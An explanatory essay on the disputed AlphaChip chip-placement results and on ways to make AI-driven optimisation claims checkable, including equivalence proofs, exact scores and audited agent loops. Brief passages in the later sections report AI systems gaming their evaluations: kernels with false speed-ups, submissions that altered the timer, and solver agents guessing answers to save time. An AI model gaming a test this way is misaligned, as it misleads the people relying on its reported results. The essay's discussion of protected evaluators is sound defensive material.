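In 2021 Google researchers claimed that an AI system could lay out part of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who needed months. The claim rests on measurements of chips that Google keeps secret, and outside researchers have disputed it for years. In their most thorough test, which a journal accepted in December 2025, they addressed most of Google's objections to an earlier test but still could not repeat the original experiment.

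### What makes a good layout

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are mostly memories, and millions of much smaller logic gates. Engineers judge the placement of these parts by several quantities:

- Wire length, because shorter wires usually save power and time. A common estimate for one connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints. For endpoints at (0, 0), (30, 10) and (20, 40), that is 30 + 40 = 70.
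- Congestion, which occurs where the wires need more room than the chip has.
- Timing, meaning how late signals arrive. If three signals are late by 50, 20 and 10 picoseconds, the worst delay is 50 and the total is 80.
- The power that the block uses and the area that it takes up.

Google's system needs tens of thousands of trials, and commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, so the system minimises a proxy cost that takes milliseconds to compute. The proxy cost is a weighted sum of estimated wire length, congestion and density (how tightly the parts are packed). The system receives this cost only after it has placed the macros one at a time and another program has placed the gates in clusters. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing so many trials and looks for ways to learn from human experts'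 layouts instead.

### The claim in Nature

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained the system for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's TPU. It then spent up to six hours on each of five new blocks. They concluded that its layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones "in all key metrics".

Their table supports this only under a loose definition of "comparable". The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, produced layouts with a smaller worst delay than the engineers' layouts on all five blocks and a smaller area on four. Its layouts used less power on three blocks and had shorter wires on three, but their total delay was lower on only two. On one block, the total delay was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' layout, though AlphaChip's layout was also 16% smaller.

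The paper also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an academic placement program, and with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement, and keeps a change that worsens the layout's score by d with probability exp(−d/t), where t is a "temperature" that gradually falls. For d = 0.001, the probability drops from 37% at t = 0.001 to 0.005% at t = 0.0001. In Google's experiments, annealing produced wires 14.4% longer than AlphaChip's and 24.1% more congestion.

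Google released the training code in January 2022, but supplied two parts, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, only as compiled programs. It has not published the five test blocks or the 20 training blocks. Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, is the only test case from the paper that outsiders can use. Patrick Madden, who wrote an early paper on placement benchmarks, told Communications of the ACM that the field has public benchmarks because everybody has a "secret sauce". *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by Google's researchers, did test an extended version of the method on a public benchmark.

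### The first re-examination and Google's reply

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They wrote open versions of the two compiled parts, built new test cases and compared Google's code with several other placers. Annealing and human experts did better than Google's method.

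Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined this study with an unpublished one from inside Google and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. His first version called the two studies "independent", but the 2024 version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, calls them "separate". According to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, Markov co-wrote the internal study without disclosing it and worked for a company that sells competing software. They also say a Google committee had found that the internal study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

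Markov also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny. Nature began a second review in September 2023 and a year later published an addendum instead of a correction. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying "there is little that actually needs correcting". That outcome counts against the allegations of misconduct, but it does not settle how AlphaChip compares with other placers on other chips.

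Their reply to the San Diego study is more specific:

- The study did not pre-train AlphaChip on other blocks, so the system had to learn placement from nothing each time. On Ariane, an untrained system took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.
- It used 26 processes to collect training data instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early on all four blocks for which it published full training curves.
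- Its chips used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's were below 7. In newer technology, congestion starts at lower densities, so the proxy cost may need different weights.
- It rewrote parts of the method, which could have introduced errors, and its authors did not supply the circuit files needed to repeat the main results, despite more than ten requests.

They also object to the comparison with commercial software, which they say came out years after their method. In May 2020, Google ran its own blind test against two commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. An engineer ranked anonymous layouts of each block, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, a score at least as lopsided as the first would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided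 as the second about once in 2,000 tests. This is the best evidence for AlphaChip against commercial tools, but Google says software licences forbid it from publishing such comparisons in full.

### The second test

The San Diego group then repeated the work with Google's objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from a pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of data-collecting processes to 256, and trained for twice the recommended time. They kept 8 GPUs because Google's researchers had recommended that setup in 2022. They also added 7-nanometre test cases, including Google's version of Ariane.

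On that version, AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 that Google's published figures give with the same weights (lower is better). This makes it hard to argue that the group doesn't know how to run the program. Annealing reached 0.750, too close to AlphaChip's result for the difference to mean much, but its estimated wire length was 14% shorter. A commercial program from Cadence produced wires 21% shorter than AlphaChip's.

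The main comparison covers three processor designs in three technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. By the group's count, AlphaChip had a lower total delay than annealing in six of nine. Neither count proves much, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in nine a quarter of the time. The results for one large design, in 45-nanometre technology, show why the choice of measure matters:

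| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Total delay | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 11 hours |
| RePlAce, 2024 version | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 19 minutes |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

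Annealing has the best proxy cost and the worst delay, and the human layout has the reverse. The group ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs by proxy cost, wire length and total delay. For a random pair of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but a smaller total delay only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 study because it left out layouts with high costs. Leaving them out does tend to weaken a correlation, but an optimiser has to choose among good layouts at the end of its search, so a proxy that can't rank them is a problem for annealing as well as AlphaChip.

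Cadence's commercial program poses the strongest challenge to AlphaChip in these results. It produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and took at most two hours. Google's objection about the release date looks weak, because Cadence has offered the program since 2019. On a 7-nanometre Ariane, the 2019, 2020 and 2021 releases all produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, though with larger total delays.

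Most of these results come from single runs, and timing is very noisy. When the group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The three runs with the random seed used in the main comparison had the three largest delays and the three highest proxy costs. That seed may have hurt Google's pre-trained model less, but the group should test the model with several other seeds. Annealing's average wire length over ten seeds was 11% shorter than AlphaChip's over nine runs, a difference of about 21 standard errors. Its average delay was also lower, but by only about two standard errors.

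Google was right that pre-training matters. Its pre-trained model usually beat training from scratch, which failed on a design made of four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros in total. On that design, annealing still got a slightly lower proxy cost and 12% shorter wires than the pre-trained model, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

The San Diego group marks every objection in Google's reply as fully resolved, which goes a bit too far. Google advises users to pre-train on their own blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. The group had no large collection of modern blocks, so it made training sets by flipping and shifting copies of a few designs. Models trained on these did worse than Google's, and training on the most varied sets didn't converge. AlphaChip might do better on a new chip after pre-training on 20 relevant blocks, but only a company that has that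 many could test this.

### Facts that a release could settle, and choices of comparison

| Disagreement | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Did too little computing or training cause the 2023 result? | A fact. Longer runs and Google's pre-trained model largely settle it for the public test cases |
| Would pre-training on similar blocks reverse the ranking? | A fact. Google could release its 20 training blocks, or a company with its own could run the test |
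| Did older technology put AlphaChip at a disadvantage? | A fact. The 7-nanometre cases help, but Google's version of Ariane lacks the data needed to measure timing |
| Can outsiders repeat the San Diego results? | A fact. The group has now published its files, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results |
| Did AlphaChip beat commercial programs on TPU blocks in 2020? | A fact. The blind test's layouts and rankings would settle it, if the licences allowed their release |
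| Is the code fully open? | Mostly a choice of words. Google counts compiled programs as open, and the San Diego group does not |
| Which version of AlphaChip should count? | A choice. Google now recommends a newer program for placing the gates, but the group tested the 2021 method without it |
| How good must the baseline be? | A choice. Google used a simple annealer, and the group added better starting layouts, more kinds of move and regular copying of the best results |
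| Should every method get the same computing time? | A choice. A researcher may insist on it, while a chip company may care only about the best layout |
| Which quantity decides the winner? | A choice, since wire length, timing and proxy cost can give different winners |

Publishing more data would let readers make these choices themselves, though it would not settle them. Someone who cares most about timing could ignore the proxy cost and rank the layouts by total delay. But confidentiality limits what both sides can publish. The San Diego group could give only relative figures for its 12-nanometre chips, because the manufacturer's data are secret.

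### What production use shows

Google has used AlphaChip in every TPU generation since 2020. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, as well as 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

This is good evidence that the layouts work and the system is worth using at Google. Markov suggested that Google might be accepting inferior layouts to support its research, but that seems unlikely for chips it spends billions on. Goldie and colleagues say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better than the engineers'.

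Production use does not show how large AlphaChip's advantage is over other methods, because Google manufactures only one layout of each block. Google's published comparison is with its own engineers, and much of the benefit may be speed. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* reports that AlphaChip placed a TPU v4 design in 24 hours, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer. AlphaChip's layout had 3% shorter wires but 23 more violations of the manufacturing rules. Saving that much time would justify using AlphaChip even if its layouts were only as good as the engineers', but it would not show that AlphaChip was better than a commercial program that takes 20 minutes.

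At the cloud prices that the San Diego group quotes, the 64-hour AlphaChip run in the table above would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. That difference matters when comparing algorithms, but for a chip company such as Google it is trivial next to the cost of weeks of an engineer's time.

Choosing layouts block by block can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose AlphaChip and the engineers are equally good, and the wire length of each layout varies independently with a standard deviation of 1%. If Google keeps whichever layout has less wire, the AlphaChip layouts it keeps will average about 1.1% less wire than the engineers' layouts they replace. Google's announcement charts AlphaChip's average reduction in wire length for each TPU generation, but doesn't say whether the averages include blocks where Google kept the engineers' layout.

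A sceptic can check the 4,096 equations behind AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme without knowing how long the system trained, on what hardware or against which baseline. Users could also run Sakana's kernels, which is how they exposed its false speed-ups. But nobody outside Google has the five TPU blocks from the Nature paper, so after more than five years the original comparison still depends on Google's own report.

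## How part of a measured claim can be made exactly checkable

Many engineering claims combine a part that can be checked exactly with a part that has to be measured. Anyone with an AlphaChip layout file can check whether two of its macros overlap, although outsiders can't check whether AlphaChip's layouts beat the engineers'. Similarly, if a team claims that a new program does the same job in less time, only the speedup has to be measured. The team can often prove that the program does the same job, or design the search so that it only produces programs that do.

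### Letting the optimiser change only what is safe

Borg first lists the machines that can run a job, then uses AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to choose among them. Replacing the rule with random numbers would strand more resources, but Borg would still send every job to a machine with room for it, a guarantee software engineers call correctness by construction.

The tile sizes in Google's matrix-multiplication kernel work similarly. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, and the tile size affects how the kernel groups them. Every grouping gives the same sum in exact arithmetic, so a bad tile size makes the kernel slow but not wrong. Computers round, however, so this guarantee covers the formula but not the last digits of the answer. For example, if every sum is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

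In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to compilers, which translate source code into machine code. A compiler can inline a function call, meaning it replaces the call with a copy of the function's code. AlphaEvolve wrote the rule that decides when to do this. LLVM, the compiler they used, first checks that inlining a particular call is allowed, and the rule only returns yes or no. *Magellan* concludes that the compiler's output is always correct. This assumes that the rest of the compiler has no bugs that a new pattern of inlining could expose, and that the rule only reads the program, although the C++ code that AlphaEvolve wrote could in principle modify the program.

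Restricting the search this way can also rule out the largest gains. A search limited to tile-size rules can never find Strassen's method. DeepMind let AlphaEvolve edit the whole FlashAttention kernel and then needed human experts to confirm that the result was correct.

### Proving that two circuits agree

AlphaEvolve also rewrote an arithmetic circuit in the part of Google's TPU that multiplies matrices. Novikov and colleagues say only that the rewrite "removed unnecessary bits" and that TPU designers confirmed it was correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and stores the result in ten bits. The largest possible sum is 255 + 255 = 510, which fits in nine bits, so the tenth bit is always 0 and an engineer can remove it.

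A computer can test all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, but testing all of the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit inputs would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second. An equivalence checker avoids testing every pair by using logic to determine whether any input, given to both circuits, would make their outputs differ.

Suppose the old circuit computes (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b), and the new one simply outputs a. If a is 0, both circuits output 0. If a is 1, the old circuit outputs b OR NOT b, which is always 1, and the new one also outputs 1. The outputs match for every input, so the circuits are equivalent. For larger circuits, a program called a SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, ruling out huge numbers of cases at once. If it finds an input on which the circuits differ, engineers can run that input to see the error. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware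 Design Verification* (2026) describes systems that return such counterexamples to a language model so that it can repair its circuit. Neural networks can also predict whether two circuits are equivalent, but the survey recommends them only as a filter because they cannot guarantee that the circuits agree on every input.

The SAT solver could have a bug too, but its answers can come with certificates. A certificate is either a set of values that makes the formula true or, if the solver reports that no such values exist, a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used these certificates to check entire SAT solvers rewritten by language models at NVIDIA. Each new version had to pass certificate checks on a set of test problems before the evaluator timed it. Over 70 rounds, four versions gave wrong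 answers or invalid proofs, and 11 crashed on some problems. In an earlier trial without written rules, the agents had tried to save time by guessing that a formula could be true.

Passing these tests does not prove that a solver is correct on every formula, so users have to keep running the proof checker. Writing and checking the proofs takes extra time.

An equivalence proof for the TPU circuit would not show how much chip area or power the rewrite saved. Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis tools, which turn circuit descriptions into logic gates, independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. A fair baseline would be the circuit synthesized from the old description. The rewrite could do better or worse than that baseline, because equivalent descriptions sometimes lead to different area,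 speed and power (*LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, 2026).

Google DeepMind (2026) has since quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve went into the next generation of TPUs. That may be a different circuit, because removing unused bits is not counterintuitive.

Equivalent circuits can also miss their timing targets. In one *CktFormalizer* (2026) experiment, an agent tried to reduce a circuit's area, but the selected design's signals arrived 0.37 nanoseconds too late, as before. Requiring proofs can favour conservative designs. *FormalRTL* (2026) used equivalence checks to generate circuit descriptions of more than 1,000 lines, but the circuits were typically larger and slower than hand-optimised ones.

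### Equivalent in which arithmetic?

In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. They show that it is sound, so it never accepts a kernel that isn't equivalent to the original. For a defined class of kernels it is also complete, so it can confirm every equivalent pair. Outside that class, it may fail to confirm a correct kernel, but the only harm is losing a good candidate.

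*LARK* (2026) has language models write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch original. It verified nine of ten kernels sampled from widely used open-source software and found a data race in the tenth. In a data race, the result depends on which of two threads reaches the same memory first, so a faulty kernel can pass a test many times before it fails. Instead of checking each kernel, people have to check LARK's formal description of what every GPU operation does, because a mistake there could make the proofs worthless.

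LARK's proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real kernels round their results. For example, a softmax kernel can skip subtracting the largest input. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction makes no difference because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same number. The shortcut could therefore be proved equivalent, even though it can overflow in 16-bit arithmetic. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports finding errors in AI-written kernels that both ordinary tests and proofs about exact numbers had missed. For now, a kernel needs both a proof of its formula and a separate check of its rounding.

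### Scores without noise

A team can also replace running time with something that a program can calculate exactly:

| Score | What is exact | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction count | The number of instructions in the program, or the number it runs on a given input | Instructions that run in parallel, and delays from memory or wrong branch predictions |
| Simulated cycles | The result of running a given program in a given simulator | Whatever the simulator simplifies |
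| Proved complexity bound | How fast the number of steps can grow with the size of the input | Constant factors, and the cost of each step on a real machine |
| Program size | The number of bytes | Speed |

These scores remove measurement noise, but an optimiser can still exploit their simplifications. Suppose a simulator counts 4 cycles for loading a number from memory and 1 cycle for adding two numbers. Program A has 10 loads and 20 additions, so it scores 60 cycles. Program B has 14 loads and 2 additions, so it scores 58, and the optimiser always chooses B. If one load in ten actually takes 200 cycles because the number isn't in the cache, A averages 256 cycles and B about 332, but rerunning the simulation would still give 60 and 58.

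Proved bounds can be misleading at practical input sizes. An algorithm that takes 100 × n × log₂ n steps beats one that takes n² steps only when n exceeds about 1,000. A library that mostly handles lists of 20 items should use the n² algorithm.

Magellan used AlphaEvolve to search for two inlining rules, one scored exactly by program size and the other by program speed, which is noisy to measure. The size rule made a Google search program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. Compiling the program again would give the same size, though only Google has the program. On more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, slightly more than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google already used. These averages depend on which programs Google chose, so the claim that the rule shrinks programs in general is still a measured one. Chen and colleagues print the 143-line rule,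 so readers can try it on open-source software.

Speed was much harder to improve. The first search ended 2.4% behind LLVM's rule, and a second, with a newer language model, had not overtaken it after about a week. A third search, which started from the best rule of the first, finished 0.61% ahead. Each round tried 40 settings, so if the search ran for 100 rounds, it produced 4,000 timings. Noise of 0.17% would then be enough to make the best of 4,000 equally good rules look 0.61% faster. The gain could still be real, but it would be much more convincing if new timings also showed it.

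### A logged search with a final test

When a claim can't avoid measurement, a team can at least stop the optimiser from choosing which measurements count. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tests a simple way to do this. It adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to a forecasting problem and uses four files:

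- instructions for the agent;
- one program that the agent may edit;
- an evaluator that it may not edit;
- a log of every attempt, including failures.

The task was to combine 23 experts' forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a single forecast. The average of their forecasts is famously hard to beat. The evaluator computed each method's typical error over 65 quarters up to the end of 2016 and gave the method only data from before the quarter it was forecasting. Claude Opus 4.6 ran three separate searches with 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then tested the final methods on that data.

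The table shows each method's error divided by that of the simple average, so numbers below 1 are improvements:

| Method | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in the search period | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Search 1, 232 experiments | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2, 228 experiments | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3, 201 experiments | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

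The second search appeared to cut the error by 49%, but cut it by 19% on new data. The third looked better than the first during the search but turned out worse than the simple average. Selection bias probably explains part of this, but the economy also changed. The advantage of the earlier method, which had not come from these searches, shrank too.

Even the final test is weak evidence that the two successful methods beat the simple average, with one-sided p-values of 0.18 and 0.13. The test covers 36 quarters, but the four quarters of 2020, when the pandemic struck, account for 87% of the simple average's total squared error. Both methods did even better without 2020, which is encouraging. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, the two methods still beat the simple average by similar amounts, but the third method went from 9% worse than the average to 4% better.

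The held-out data were not on the agent's computer, but some of the growth figures may have been in Claude's training data. Avoiding this completely would mean waiting for new data, and another 36 quarters would take nine years.

The log also shows how the agent interpreted its instructions. Shin asked the agent to tune one existing method without combining it with others, but also to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. All three searches eventually moved beyond tuning. The log records when this happened and how many attempts each search made, which readers need to know to estimate selection bias. However, nobody can tell from a log whether the team ran other searches and left them out. Shin's public archive also lacks the code for most discarded attempts, so readers can't rerun them all.

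### Protecting the evaluator and repeating the measurement

In Shin's experiment, the agent was instructed not to edit the evaluator, but nothing physically prevented it from doing so. Shin could detect a change afterwards, and recommends restricting file permissions and internet access. Running the evaluator on a separate machine that returns only a score would be safer still, and would have stopped the 134 kernel submissions in Lin and colleagues' study that altered the timer. However, this takes more engineering work and gives the agent less information when its code fails. A protected evaluator can still be wrong, and if the team corrects it during the search, the team has to rescore the earlier candidates.

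Repeating a measurement elsewhere shows how much it depends on the original setup. Yu and colleagues developed their solvers on problems from the 2024 SAT Competition and tested them on those from 2025. On NVIDIA's machines, their best solver solved 347 problems and the competition's winner solved 334. The winner had solved only 327 in the official competition, which used different hardware, so comparing 347 with the official figure would have increased the lead from 13 problems to 20. The competition's top solvers finished in the same order on NVIDIA's machines as in the official results.

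A rerun by the competition's organisers would be more independent, and it need not take much computing time. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, one solver needs at most about 560 processor hours for 400 problems. A single party should agree before the rerun to publish its result, because a company that asks five groups to repeat a measurement and quotes the best result reintroduces selection bias. Where the hardware or workload is private, only people whom the company admits can repeat the measurement.

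Publishing the code and every raw measurement lets readers choose their own summary. Suppose the old program always takes 10 seconds, while five runs of the new one take 9, 9, 9, 9 and 14. The median falls by 10%, but the average doesn't change. If a company publishes only one of these figures, readers can't calculate the other or see the slowest run, which some of them may care about most.

Companies often have good reasons to keep code and data secret, but they can publish some measurements without releasing either. Google could release the weekly share of stranded resources in each cluster before and after it introduced AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, without revealing any customer's jobs. Outsiders could then calculate a margin of error for the 0.7% figure, though they would still have to trust Google's records.
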